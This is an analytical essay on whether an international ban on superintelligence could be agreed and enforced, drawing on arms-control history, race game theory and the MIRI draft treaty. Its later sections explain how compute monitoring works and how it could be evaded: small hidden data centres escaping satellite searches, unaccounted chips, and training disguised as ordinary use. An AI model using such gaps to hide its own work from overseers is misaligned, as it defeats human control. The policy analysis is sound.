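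Britain gave up its own slave trade before it tried to stop anyone else's. Foreigners still suspected its motives, but they could not accuse it of keeping the trade for itself. British courts also restrained the government. In 1840 a naval officer, Joseph Denman, freed about 800 captives at Gallinas in West Africa and destroyed the traders' buildings. A trader sued him, and Denman won after six years. But in 1842 the government's lawyers withdrew their support for such raids, and other officers became more cautious. Abolitionists had reason to be frustrated that the law was protecting slave traders, but it also kept the world's strongest navy from setting its own limits.

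A country enforcing an AI ban would have many opportunities to abuse its power. It could define the ban so that only foreign competitors broke it. The November rule already exempts many sales to American-owned businesses from the new licence requirements in Malaysia and the other four countries. The exemption may be sensible, since those businesses are less likely to pass chips to China, but a Malaysian company that has to wait for a licence could reasonably see it as favouritism. An enforcer could also sell exemptions or use inspections to steal trade secrets.

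The worst abuse by an enforcing power would be to keep developing advanced AI in secret. Britain could gain little from smuggling a few slaves while it stopped others from doing so, but a state that built superintelligence after everyone else had given it up might become impossible to resist. Emery-Xu and colleagues point out that the United States did not use its brief monopoly on nuclear weapons to dominate the world, but they see no reason to assume that whoever first develops transformative AI would be as restrained.

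Other states could refuse to give an enforcer permanent authority. The NPT originally ran for 25 years, which gave countries without nuclear weapons a chance to demand progress on disarmament before they renewed it. According to *A subtle call to greatness*, American diplomats outmanoeuvred most of the world's governments at the 1995 conference and won an unconditional, indefinite extension. The non-nuclear states have had less to bargain with since. If an AI treaty had a fixed term, like the five years Finke recommends, smaller countries could refuse to renew it if the enforcer had broken the ban itself.

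## Rival states and bans that great powers refuse

No country is strong enough to make both the United States and China give up superintelligence, so each would have to decide to stop. That decision would depend on what each government expects to gain from racing and what it expects its rival to do. Game theorists distinguish two situations here. They are easy to confuse because in both, two rivals can end up racing when each would have preferred that neither did.

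In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing, no matter what the other does. An agreement to stop won't last without outside punishment, because each side wants to break it even when it is certain that the other will keep it. In an assurance game, each side prefers restraint if the other is restrained, but prefers to race if the other races. An agreement can then last without outside punishment, as long as both sides trust each other to keep it. In Jean-Jacques Rousseau's classic illustration, a group of hunters can catch a deer only if they all stay at their posts. Each would rather have a share of the deer than a hare, but a hunter who expects the others to leave should go after the nearest hare.

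### An invented example

Suppose two states are deciding whether to race to superintelligence. A state that races alone gains 10, and each state would lose 100 in a catastrophe. These numbers are invented.

If racing alone carries a 5 per cent risk of a catastrophe with a loss of 100, the expected loss is 5. The gain from racing is 10, so a state will race even if its rival holds back. An expected penalty of 6, such as a fine of 12 with a 50 per cent chance of detection, would raise the expected loss to 11, and the state would do better not to race.

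If the risk is 20 per cent, the expected loss is 20, and a state will hold back even with no penalty for racing, provided its rival does too. But if the rival races, the state faces that 20 per cent risk whatever it does. Joining the race adds 5 percentage points of risk, an expected loss of 5, while staying out means a loss of 15 because the rival gets far ahead. The state therefore races too, and both end up with a 25 per cent chance of catastrophe.

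The table gives the expected result for one of the two states. It assumes that a second racer adds 5 points of risk in either case, and that neither state gets the gain of 10 when both race.

| Who races | Result if racing alone carries a 5 per cent risk | Result if it carries a 20 per cent risk |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Neither state | 0 | 0 |
| This state only | +5 | −10 |
| The rival only | −20 | −35 |
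| Both states | −10 | −25 |

The states are in a prisoner's dilemma if the risk is 5 per cent and an assurance game if it is 20 per cent. A state that puts the risk at 20 per cent should hold back only if it thinks its rival is more likely than not to do the same. If the risk were 50 per cent and the other numbers stayed the same, the state should hold back if it thought there was more than a one-in-five chance that its rival would too.

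With a penalty of 6, a state that sees a 5 per cent risk is willing to hold back only if it is more than 80 per cent sure that its rival will too. For a state to hold back whatever its rival does, the penalty would have to be above 10.

States act on their own estimates of the risk, which may differ. If one government puts the risk at 20 per cent and its rival puts it at 5 per cent, the less worried one races. The more worried one expects this, so it races too. Too little worry about the danger or too little trust in the rival is enough to start a race.

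In a 2016 paper, Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled teams that could win a race to build advanced AI by neglecting safety. They found that the danger could rise when teams knew more about one another's abilities, because teams in a close race neglect safety more. A government would need to know that its rival had stopped, but it might act more recklessly if it learned that the rival was only a month behind.

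### Whether a state that understood the danger would join

In *Wouldn’t some nations reject a ban?*, on If Anyone Builds It, the website for their 2025 book, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that rivalry would mostly cease to be a problem if governments accepted their view that superintelligence would kill everyone. They reason that a leader who expected to die would have no reason to rush ahead and every reason to help enforce a treaty. They point out that even North Korea, which built nuclear weapons in defiance of international law, has not used them on its enemies. They grant that some state might gamble if AI offered a 95 per cent chance of great wealth and power and a 5 per cent chance of killing everyone, but they think the real odds are nothing like that.

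The logic is sound. In the invented example, a higher risk turns a prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game, and a still higher risk lowers the amount of trust required for cooperation. But this works only if the danger is real, leaders come to believe in it, and they believe their rivals believe in it too.

Experts disagree about how real the danger is. The median AI researcher surveyed in 2023 put the risk at 5 per cent, and Yudkowsky and Soares accept that a state might gamble at those odds. They may be right that the risk is higher, but a government that listened to typical researchers would still be well informed in the ordinary sense, and it might race. If only governments that share the book's conclusion count as understanding the threat, the claim is true almost by definition and is little use for predicting what any real government will do.

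Leaders have also accepted dangers they believed were real when the alternative looked worse. John F. Kennedy later told his adviser Theodore Sorensen that he had put the chance of war over Cuba in October 1962 at between one in three and even. He blockaded the island anyway because he was unwilling to leave Soviet missiles there. In the same crisis, Fidel Castro urged the Soviet Union to launch a nuclear strike if the Americans invaded, and he said afterwards that he had expected Cuba to be destroyed. Castro was an extreme case, and Soviet leaders ignored his advice. Kennedy, who was not suicidal, was more typical, but he was reacting to something his rival had already done.

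North Korea fits the argument poorly. It has not used nuclear weapons, but it built them against the wishes of every great power because it wanted protection from stronger enemies. A government might want superintelligence for the same reason if it did not think that building it would be fatal in itself.

Even if two rival governments both feared advanced AI, each would have to convince the other that it was sincere. Warnings require little sacrifice, and a rival may suspect that they are a trick to slow it down. In August 1985 the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, made a larger sacrifice by stopping nuclear tests without waiting for the United States to do the same. The pause may have helped persuade some people in the West that he was serious, but the American government kept testing, and the Soviet Union resumed its own tests in February 1987. Later that year, the two countries agreed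 to scrap all their medium-range land-based missiles and to let each other's inspectors watch.

Yudkowsky and Soares propose a way to deal with governments that never accept the danger. If the United States, China, Russia, Germany, Japan and Britain all believed that their survival depended on a ban, they could threaten any other country that broke it, and use military force as a last resort. In the example's terms, they could raise the penalty well above 10, which would probably deter a small country. But the two countries most able to build superintelligence are both among the enforcers, and persuading them is the hardest part of the problem. The coalition could form only after that, so the proposal helps explain how a ban could last more than how it would start.

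### Landmines

Campaigners who could not win over the great powers have sometimes gone ahead without them. The first big modern success of this approach was the campaign against antipersonnel landmines, which explode when a person steps on them. Six organisations founded the International Campaign to Ban Landmines in 1992, when mines left from old wars were killing or maiming thousands of people a year, many of them farmers and children.

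Governments first discussed landmines under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 agreement that also produced the ban on blinding lasers. Its members decide by consensus, so any member can block a proposal. At a conference that ended in 1996, they considered restrictions on mines but could not even put a ban on the agenda. Canada and a group of mostly small and middle-sized countries then started separate talks. *The Hague and Ottawa Conventions* (Rutherford, 1999) explains that these talks allowed majority voting. The delegates never held a vote, but everyone knew they could, so a government that wanted to weaken the text first had to find many allies.

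At the final drafting conference for the landmine treaty, the United States presented five demands as a package: an exception for Korea, a later starting date, a different definition of a mine, stronger verification, and a right to withdraw in a national emergency. The other governments refused, and in December 1997, 122 states signed the treaty without the United States, Russia or China. The treaty has almost no means of checking compliance. Rutherford argues that this mattered less than it would for nuclear or biological weapons, because cheating on landmines would not seriously endanger another country's security. He also thinks that most signatories gave up nothing they needed for their defence.

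The Mine Ban Treaty changed the conduct of some states that never joined. Legal exports of antipersonnel mines almost stopped. The United States scattered mines in the 1991 Gulf War but did not use them in its later wars, apart from one reported incident in Afghanistan in 2002. In 2014 it promised to follow most of the treaty's rules everywhere except the Korean peninsula. Members destroyed more than 55 million stockpiled mines, and recorded casualties fell from over 9,000 in 1999 to under 4,000 in 2013.

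Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022 reversed part of this. Russian forces laid mines on a huge scale, and Ukraine, a member of the treaty, used some too. In November 2024 the United States agreed to supply Ukraine with antipersonnel mines. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania left the treaty in December 2025, Finland in January 2026 and Poland in February. All five border Russia and had decided they might need mines to slow an invasion. Finland had destroyed about a million mines after joining in 2012.

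Ukraine could not leave as easily, because a member that withdraws during a war remains bound by the treaty until the war ends. In July 2025 it announced instead that it was suspending its obligations, and other members objected that the treaty does not allow this. American negotiators had asked in 1997 for a right to withdraw in an emergency. Campaigners had good reason to refuse, since a weapons ban does little good if it lapses whenever somebody wants to use the weapon, but the refusal did not stop Ukraine from suspending its obligations during a war.

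For the countries near Russia, giving up mines was an assurance game, in that they were willing to do without them while they thought Russia was unlikely to attack. About 160 states still belong to the Mine Ban Treaty. Most of them are far from any army that might invade, and there is no sign yet that many want to leave.

### Cluster munitions and nuclear weapons

Cluster munitions are bombs and shells that scatter smaller explosives over a wide area, and some of those fail to explode until a civilian picks them up. *Banning Evil* (Garcia 2012) describes how the campaign against them repeated the landmine campaign almost step for step. After Israel's war in Lebanon in 2006, members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons failed to agree on a response. Norway, which had many cluster munitions itself, invited willing governments to Oslo, and 107 states adopted a ban in May 2008. Britain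 signed even though its forces had often used the weapons. The United States, Russia, China, Israel, Pakistan and Brazil stayed out. Finland supported the ban at first but withdrew its support because it feared Russia.

Garcia considered it "highly unlikely" that any country with moral ambitions would ever use cluster munitions again. For some years this seemed reasonable. The United States restricted its own stocks, and in 2016 it held up a delivery to Saudi Arabia, which had been dropping American cluster bombs on Yemen. Later that year the last American manufacturer, Textron, stopped making them after protests from campaigners and investors. Then in July 2023 the United States began sending cluster shells to Ukraine, which was running out of ordinary shells. Ukraine used them against Russian forces, which had been firing their own since the invasion began. In March 2025 Lithuania became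 the first country to leave the treaty. Yusupov (2026), in *Key Developments in Humanitarian Disarmament*, notes new threats that countries will buy these weapons.

Stigma seems to have influenced holdouts when they were fighting weaker enemies and had other weapons that worked almost as well. It also worked on companies like Textron, for which cluster bombs were a small and embarrassing part of the business. It failed when a government was short of ammunition or thought its country might not survive. A government that feared a rival's superintelligence would probably think its country's survival was at risk, even in peacetime.

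The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons has had even less effect on the states it most concerns. In July 2017, 122 governments voted for it, and it took effect in January 2021. The nuclear powers boycotted the talks, and the United States, Britain and France said they did not intend ever to join. Supporters hoped the treaty would make it shameful to own nuclear weapons, not only to use them. A few banks and pension funds have stopped investing in companies that make them, but according to Yusupov, nuclear-armed states still resist disarmament and have increased spending on their arsenals. Germany and Norway, which rely on American nuclear protection, sent observers to the members' first two meetings but stayed away from the third, in March 2025.

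Landmine campaigners asked the great powers to give up a weapon they could do without, but the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons would require them to give up the one they value most. More than seventy countries have joined the treaty, and none of them had nuclear weapons to give up. A treaty against superintelligence would start in much the same position if its members were countries with no frontier AI companies.

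### Thirteen years of talks on autonomous weapons

Autonomous weapons choose and attack targets without a human making the final decision. In November 2013 the members of the CCW agreed to discuss them, and they first met to do so in May 2014. Campaigners hoped for a ban before armies came to depend on the weapons.

The CCW's consensus rule shaped the talks from the start. Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups, complained in *Fragile diplomatic talks on killer robots limp forward* (2018) that one state or a small group could frustrate the majority. A review conference in 2021 ended without a decision to negotiate. *The world just blew a ‘historic opportunity’ to stop killer robots* (Kahn, 2021) lists the United States, Russia, Britain, India and Israel among the opponents. In October 2023, the UN secretary-general and the president of the International Committee of the Red Cross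 (ICRC) jointly called for a treaty by 2026. A month later, CCW members told a group of experts to work out elements of a possible instrument, without deciding whether it would be binding. The mandate, reproduced by the UN's disarmament office (UNODA, 2025), required the group to do even this by consensus.

China's position shows how a state can support a ban without giving up much. In 2018 the country said it favoured a ban on using fully autonomous weapons, but not on developing them. It also defined them narrowly, as weapons that nobody could switch off once launched, which few armies would want.

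In September 2026 the experts finally agreed on a text that, according to AFP's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026), defined the weapons and was a first step towards possible treaty talks. But Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026) reports that Russia, the United States and others had insisted on cuts. The final version dropped all mention of design and development, as well as requirements that the weapons be predictable, reliable and traceable. Russia and the United States were thus unwilling to accept limits on developing these weapons even in a non-binding document. A ban on superintelligence would have to restrict development above all.

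Supporters of a treaty went into the decisive conference that November with the support of many states. On 29 October a committee of the UN General Assembly voted 163 to 5, with 9 abstentions, for the CCW to move on to negotiations. *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026) lists the five opponents as the United States, Russia, Belarus, North Korea and Israel. The resolution did not specify that the result should be binding, which may be why it got so many votes. During the conference, Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding agreement or were open to negotiating one.

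The conference opened in Geneva on 16 November, and Russia blocked the agenda on the first day. On the eve of the meeting, Løvold's *Russian bid to sideline the EU threatens to derail AI weapons treaty* reported that diplomats expected Russia to object to letting observers such as the European Union speak. The main proposal was to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how this proposal was weakened during the week. By Thursday evening, delegates had put its key words in square brackets, which mark disputed text, and somebody had suggested "consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate". On Friday, a new draft used the term "framework protocol", which nobody seemed able to explain.

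That night the majority kept making concessions in the hope that Russia and the United States would agree. The protocol became an instrument with binding and non-binding parts. At about two in the morning, the draft still called for members to negotiate an instrument that would include "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to those words and to "negotiate", and by half past three the chair's text contained neither. Members agreed instead to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument".

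The experts have 2027 and 2028 to write the text. According to Jurist, a legal news service, members will decide only after that whether it should be a binding protocol, and any of them can still refuse. The United States had argued for voluntary rules, and Russia had argued that the laws of war already cover autonomous weapons.

The Swiss government, whose ambassador chaired the conference, called the result a "significant step forward" in a press release quoted in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026). The ICRC (2026) regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate binding rules. There was some progress, since the experts can now draft an instrument, whereas before they could only formulate its elements. That is not much for three years of work, during which armies in Ukraine and elsewhere were making their drones more autonomous.

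### What majority voting could change

The consensus rule explains only part of this, but it did affect how delegates behaved. In the landmine talks, a government that wanted to weaken the treaty risked being outvoted, whereas in Geneva the majority kept giving way because it feared a veto. Without the rule, about a hundred governments could probably have started negotiating a treaty that week.

Al-Monitor (2026) reported that Robert in den Bosch, the chair of the expert talks, warned in March that some countries might pursue a breakaway treaty if the CCW failed to agree. Landmine and cluster munition campaigners both took that route. A breakaway treaty could embarrass manufacturers and some American allies, but a majority vote would not make the United States or Russia sign it. Both see a large military advantage in autonomous weapons, which can keep attacking when an enemy jams their radio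 links, and both would be free to use them against the countries that had given them up.

The one advantage of consensus is that any ban it produces has the great powers' agreement. The ban on blinding lasers was adopted this way and included them, but they gave up little by agreeing to it.

### A ban that one holdout could defeat

The landmine treaty saved lives without the great powers because its benefits add up country by country. After Mozambique finished clearing its minefields in 2015, farmers there were safer whatever Russia did. A ban on superintelligence is closer to what economists call a weakest-link problem, in which everyone's safety depends on the least cooperative participant. If the campaigners are right about the danger, even a treaty with 190 members would not protect anyone from a capable state that stayed outside it.

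Eradicating smallpox was a weakest-link problem that states solved. The disease could spread back from any country that still had it, so the campaign had to reach them all. The Soviet Union proposed eradication in 1958 and donated vaccine, the United States later supplied money and staff, and the last natural case occurred in Somalia in 1977. The two superpowers cooperated despite the Cold War, but no government gained anything from having smallpox among its own people, so holding out offered no advantage. Both superpowers did keep samples of the virus in their laboratories.

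For a ban on superintelligence, the number of holdouts matters less than their ability to build it. Most countries could not, so a ban could begin with the few that might, without the approval of 128 governments. A small group can bargain privately and trade concessions on other subjects, which would make negotiations easier than the autonomous weapons talks. But neither the United States nor China could ignore a breach by the other the way each can ignore the other's landmines, and this would make agreement harder. The group of capable states would probably grow as computing became cheaper.

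Smaller countries have influence over AI that the landmine campaigners lacked. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, and Taiwan and South Korea manufacture most of those chips and their memory. If these governments agreed to withhold supplies from anyone building superintelligence, they could slow both the United States and China. But they depend on the United States for their defence, and the Netherlands has so far restricted sales to China largely because the Americans asked it to. They would be taking a serious risk by using the same power against Washington.

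A treaty can also be written so that no member has to stop before its main rivals do. The 1996 treaty banning all nuclear tests takes effect only when 44 named countries have ratified it, including every state that then had nuclear weapons or might soon build them. India had blocked the text in a forum that worked by consensus, so Australia took it to the UN General Assembly, which adopted it by a large majority. The 44-country rule reassures each country that it won't be bound while a listed rival is free, but it also gives each of the 44 a veto. In 2025 nine of them, including the United States, China and Russia, were still keeping the treaty out of force. Even so, North Korea was the only country that openly tested a nuclear weapon between 1999 and 2025. The older nuclear powers had already run hundreds of tests and could study their warheads by computer, so they gave up less than a country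 building its first bomb would have. A treaty on superintelligence could use a much shorter list, perhaps only the United States and China at first, and neither would have to stop until both had ratified it.

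## Whether violations can be detected and stopped

Between 1968 and 1972, hijackers seized more than a hundred American airliners. In January 1973 American airlines began searching every passenger, and a month later Cuba, where many of the hijackers had gone, agreed to prosecute them or send them back. Hijackings of American planes soon became rare. Hijacking was already a crime, but airlines could now find weapons before passengers boarded.

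Nadelmann thought that this kind of difference goes a long way to explain why some prohibitions work and others fail. In Nadelmann's account, an activity is hard to suppress when:

- people need few resources and little expertise to do it;
- they can easily hide it;
- nobody involved is likely to report it;
- demand is strong and there is no good substitute.

Drugs meet all four conditions. Farmers can grow opium poppies and coca with ordinary tools, and smugglers can hide a valuable amount in a suitcase. The buyer and the seller both want the sale, so neither calls the police. Many users are addicted and will not accept anything else.

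Nearly every state has joined the UN conventions against drugs. Sweenie (2014), in *The Relationship between Norms and Hegemony*, counts 184 states in the 1961 convention on narcotics, 183 in the 1971 convention on newer drugs such as amphetamines, and 189 in the 1988 convention on trafficking. In 1998 the United Nations began a ten-year campaign for a drug-free world. By 2008 the number of opiate users had risen by about 35 per cent and the number of cocaine users by 27 per cent, while the world's population had grown by about 14 per cent.

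Governments may have made this worse by concentrating on the wrong part of the trade. Paoli, Greenfield and Reuter, in *Change is Possible*, found that international drug control has dealt almost entirely with supply. Cocaine is cheap in the countries that produce it, so smugglers can replace a shipment lost there at little cost, and even a large increase in seizures barely affects buyers in New York or London.

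Drug laws still achieve something, since prohibitions often shrink a market, though taxpayers pay for the enforcement, criminals earn the profits, and each remaining sale may do more harm (Caulkins, 2025). A government might reasonably accept that trade-off for heroin, but if the campaigners are right, halving the number of superintelligence projects would not be enough.

### Biological and chemical weapons

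Nadelmann wrote mainly about crimes that private people commit and governments try to stop. But a government could itself violate an AI ban, and it can post guards around a site and imprison anyone who talks about it. Arms control is a better guide to that problem, and two treaties on similar weapons dealt with it very differently.

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans states from making or keeping germs and toxins in types or quantities that have no peaceful purpose, but it has no inspectors. Kelle (2014) explains in *Prohibiting Chemical and Biological Weapons* that the convention's members never agreed to make verification one of its principles. Inspection would have been difficult anyway, because vaccine factories use much the same equipment as biological weapons factories.

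The Soviet Union helped to draft the Biological Weapons Convention but soon began to violate it through a secret programme that employed tens of thousands of people, many of them in Biopreparat, an organisation that claimed to do civilian research. In April 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than sixty people. The Soviet government blamed bad meat, and American officials who suspected the truth had no right to inspect the site. The West learned the extent of the programme only after a senior Biopreparat scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain in 1989. President Boris Yeltsin admitted the programme existed in 1992.

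Governments negotiated the Chemical Weapons Convention, completed in 1993, with these suspicions in mind, and the end of the Cold War had made inspections easier to accept. Members must declare their stocks and factories and let inspectors in. They declared 97 production facilities and more than 72,000 tonnes of chemical agents, and inspectors confirmed the destruction of the last declared stocks in July 2023. It also helped that most armies had little use for gas by then and that governments already found it repugnant.

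The inspectors were much less successful at finding weapons that governments did not declare. Syria kept part of its arsenal. In September 2017 the inspectors confirmed that Russia had destroyed all the weapons it had declared, but six months later Russian operatives used a nerve agent against a former spy in the English city of Salisbury. An assassination requires only a few grams, which no inspection system could be expected to find.

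### Training, running and research

A ban on superintelligence could apply to training new models, running existing ones, or researching the algorithms behind them. Training produces a file of numbers called weights, which anyone who obtains it can copy and run. The table applies Nadelmann's four conditions to each activity.

| | Training a frontier model | Running an existing model | Research on algorithms |
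| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Resources and expertise | Tens of thousands of chips or more, and hundreds of specialists | A few chips and ordinary engineering skill, for someone who has the weights | A few good researchers, with some chips for experiments |
| Ease of hiding | Hard, because of the power and cooling it needs | Easy for a few copies, hard for a large business | Easy, since an idea takes up no space |
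| Chance of a report | Fairly high, with many staff and suppliers | Low, since users want the service | Low in a small team |
| Demand and substitutes | Very strong, with older models as a partial substitute | Very strong, but a ban could leave most uses legal | Strong, since better methods save money |

Frontier training is about as hard to hide as a chemical weapons factory, so a ban on it has a reasonable chance of working. Algorithms are easier to hide, more like biological weapons or drugs. A ban on running a few copies of a model whose weights are already public would be close to hopeless, although running a million copies at once would still take many chips.

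### The draft agreement

The most complete plan for verifying a ban comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the American non-profit where Yudkowsky and Soares work. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, November 2025) contains a full treaty text with a commentary on each article.

The draft defines superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Nobody could safely test whether an AI meets that definition, because it depends on an outcome. The draft avoids this problem by setting limits on the number of operations used in training and presuming that anyone who exceeds them without permission is trying to build superintelligence.

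| Training | Rule |
| --- | --- |
| Up to 10²² operations | No permission needed |
| From 10²² to 10²⁴ | American and Chinese inspectors at the site must approve it after seeing the code and data, and developers may use only methods on an approved list |
| Above 10²⁴ | Banned, with possible exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars |
| More than 10²³ of further training on a model that predates the agreement | Banned |

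These limits are strict. The ban would start at a tenth of the training compute at which the European Union presumes systemic risk. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released in December 2024, used about three times the permitted maximum. Companies could keep running their existing models.

To enforce the limits, governments would have to know where the chips are. Under the draft, every group of chips with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100s would have to be in a declared facility within 120 days of the agreement taking effect. Governments would have to register the type, number and location of these chips, update the register every 90 days, and give two weeks' notice before moving any of them. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect very few hobbyists. That many chips would need about a week to perform 10²² operations and two years to perform 10²⁴.

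Inspectors would follow new chips from the factory to a declared facility, and factories they could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips. Inside the facilities, they could use cameras, measure electricity use and network traffic, and rerun declared jobs to see whether the results matched. If inspectors could not tell what the chips were doing, the owner would have to switch them off.

The draft would also stop research on more efficient training of general-purpose models, on training spread across many small sites, and on better AI chips, while leaving researchers free to work on particular applications such as drug discovery. Scher and colleagues admit that restricting research is "controversial and normally a bad idea". To check compliance, American and Chinese officials would interview researchers, track where they worked and place auditors in some organisations.

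The United States and China would run the agreement through an Executive Council, which other powerful states might join later. Either the United States or China could veto a decision. A technical body would manage the register and could change the limits immediately in an emergency, but such a change would lapse after thirty days unless the council approved it.

Countries that stayed outside could not buy AI chips or the machines for making them. They could still rent chips in member countries under the same monitoring, although members could withdraw that access too. If an outsider or a cheating member kept working towards superintelligence, members could impose sanctions and then take what the draft calls "protective actions". These could include striking first, and the draft justifies them as self-defence.

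### Where the draft is weakest

Scher and colleagues call their numbers guesses, because nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous model. They expect their plan would have worked if governments had adopted it in 2025, but warn that new methods needing fewer chips could defeat it. They also recognise that a member government might hide a project, and that no government yet wants such an agreement.

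Scher and colleagues concentrated on training because the models of August 2025 did not seem able to do much to advance AI research. If models could do that, they wrote, governments would also have to control how people used them, which would require more intrusive monitoring. METR's estimate of faster progress at Anthropic suggests that models can now contribute substantially to AI research. Inspectors enforcing an agreement signed now would therefore have to distinguish a data centre where AI agents are writing accounting software from one where they are designing new AI models. Scher and colleagues did not know how hard that would be, and nobody has shown that inspectors could do it reliably.

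The MIRI draft's rules on surprise inspections are also weak. A government that suspected a hidden site could ask for an inspection within 24 hours, but the Executive Council would have to agree unanimously, so the United States and China could each block inspections on their own territory, where the danger would be greatest. The draft relies on American and Chinese spies to compensate for this. The Chemical Weapons Convention has a stronger rule, under which a surprise inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of its council votes to stop it. But no member asked for one in the convention's first 25 years, so that rule is largely untested.

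### What inspectors could do now

In *How to Catch a GPU* (July 2026), Koopmanschap and Barten compare the MIRI draft with seven other proposals. They divide enforcement into keeping known chips within the rules, tracking new chips, and finding hidden chips. They think governments could do the first two with enough effort, since inspectors can turn off the power to a known facility and only a few companies can make advanced chips. They expect the search for hidden chips to fail first.

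A data centre with 10,000 H100s uses about 10 megawatts of electricity, and satellites can usually find it because its cooling equipment is unusually large for a building of its size. In one test, software that searched satellite images for data centres found all of those above 10 megawatts but missed all four of the smaller ones. With 1,000 H100s, the cooling equipment looks like that of a hospital or a supermarket. A hundred H100s fit inside a 12-metre shipping container. Koopmanschap and Barten caution that these figures come from public research, and that intelligence agencies may be better at finding data centres. A government trying to hide a site could also make it harder to find, and they could not rule out a hidden facility with as many as 100,000 H100s.

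These sizes are a serious problem for the MIRI limits. At the speeds Scher and colleagues assume, 10,000 H100s would reach the banned level of 10²⁴ operations in a little over a day, and 1,000 in less than two weeks. A satellite search would therefore miss many sites that could break the rule, and governments would have to rely on sales records, customs documents and informers to find them.

Those records are incomplete. Epoch AI has identified the owners of 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips, but has located the buildings for only 15 per cent. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that about a million chips might remain unaccounted for after a more thorough search. Most of these probably belong to ordinary businesses, but a small fraction would be enough for a secret project.

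Monitoring a known facility looks more practical, if people do most of it. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026), which covers checks on American export controls, rates visits by inspectors as an established method and video inspections as relatively established. The paper considers it a new idea to ask a buyer, at short notice, to send back a few chips to prove that they are still there. Governments could practise these methods on exports before they needed them for a treaty.

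Automatic monitoring is further away. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, rated twenty technical methods and found that the ones a treaty needs most are the least developed. Cloud companies already record how many chips each customer uses and for how long. Software can also recognise AI training from its power and network use with 95 per cent accuracy, but researchers have not systematically tested it against people who disguise their work. A tamper-resistant meter inside each chip would be much better. Ansari cites an estimate that chip companies would need between 18 months and four years to develop one and another four years to get it into enough machines, which means 2032 at the earliest if they started now. Scher and colleagues, however, think that once such devices are developed, owners could fit them to existing chips within a year or two.

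Inspectors might manage without meters for a while. In 2025, training a model required much faster connections between chips than running one, so restricting chips to slower cables could have prevented most training while allowing ordinary use. But developers increasingly train models on the models' own attempts at a task, and producing those attempts looks a lot like ordinary use.

Ansari argues that inspectors can use equipment that is possible to break, as long as they can tell afterwards that someone interfered with it, as nuclear inspectors do with their seals. This is sensible for monitoring a government that would face serious consequences if caught. It would help less with one that needed only a few weeks and no longer cared about being caught.

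### How soon better algorithms would defeat a limit

Better algorithms weaken any fixed compute limit. The strongest objection to the MIRI draft is that they could make its limits ineffective within a few years.

In September 2026, Epoch AI's *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* estimated that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year. This estimate measures the price of using AI, so it doesn't show that a compute limit becomes 13 times weaker every year. Prices also fall when chips get cheaper, when companies accept lower profits, and when a developer distils a large model into a small one that is cheaper to run, though someone must first train the large one.

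The matching figure for training is Epoch AI's 2024 estimate that the computing needed halves about every eight months, which Scher and colleagues round to a factor of three a year. At that rate, if superintelligence would take 10²⁷ operations with today's methods, a thousand times the MIRI limit, a developer could build it within the limit after a little over six years. If it would take only 10²⁵ operations, that would take about two years. Using the 13-fold figure by mistake would give less than three years in the first case and less than one in the second.

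The limits in proposed bans differ by a similar amount. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, two of the plans they studied would ban training only above 10²⁷ operations. The gap between that limit and MIRI's equals about six years of progress at the 2024 rate.

That rate may be an underestimate now that AI does part of the research. If efficiency were improving twice as fast, the computing needed would fall by a factor of nine each year. The next table starts with a model that takes 100,000 H100s to train today, and shows when a smaller facility could train an equally capable one in the same amount of time.

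| Facility size (H100-equivalents) | Years at a factor of 3 | Years at a factor of 9 | Whether outsiders could find it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10,000 | 2.1 | 1.0 | Usually, unless someone is hiding it |
| 1,000 | 4.2 | 2.1 | With difficulty |
| 100 | 6.3 | 3.1 | Hardly ever from outside |
| 16 | 8.0 | 4.0 | It would be exempt from MIRI's register |

Progress also comes in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computing needed by a factor of about seven, equal to nearly two years of ordinary progress. A similar discovery after a ban could make a limit on computing useless before inspectors heard about it. If the limit also slowed research, the dates in the table would come later.

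### Lowering the limit

The simplest response to improving methods is to lower the limit, which the MIRI draft allows. But each reduction affects more people. There are about 300 to 1,300 data centres above 10 megawatts worldwide, and 10,000 to 30,000 above 100 kilowatts. After enough reductions, governments would have to monitor home computers. Scher and colleagues doubt that this is possible and say it would be wrong even if it were. Lowering the limit can therefore extend a ban by some years, but it can't sustain one for decades while efficiency keeps improving.

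### Restricting research

The draft also restricts research, because better algorithms would make the limit less effective. Scher and colleagues think governments could enforce this restriction because few people can do the research. They estimate that the leading companies have about 5,000 technical staff, and believe that a few hundred of them are essential.

The small number of people now doing this work is encouraging, but many more could take it up. About 70,000 people attend the main AI conferences, and millions have basic training in the subject. AI agents could also do some of the research, and officials could learn little about that from employment records or interviews. The agents would need chips, so inspectors in data centres would have to detect their work.

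A research ban would also be hard to reconcile with free speech. The draft's main precedent is the American law that makes information about nuclear weapons secret from the moment someone thinks of it. In 1979 the US government used that law to stop a magazine, *The Progressive*, from explaining how a hydrogen bomb works. It dropped the case after another publication printed similar information, so the Supreme Court never decided whether the law was constitutional. Nuclear secrets also began in government laboratories, whereas AI researchers have published their methods for decades.

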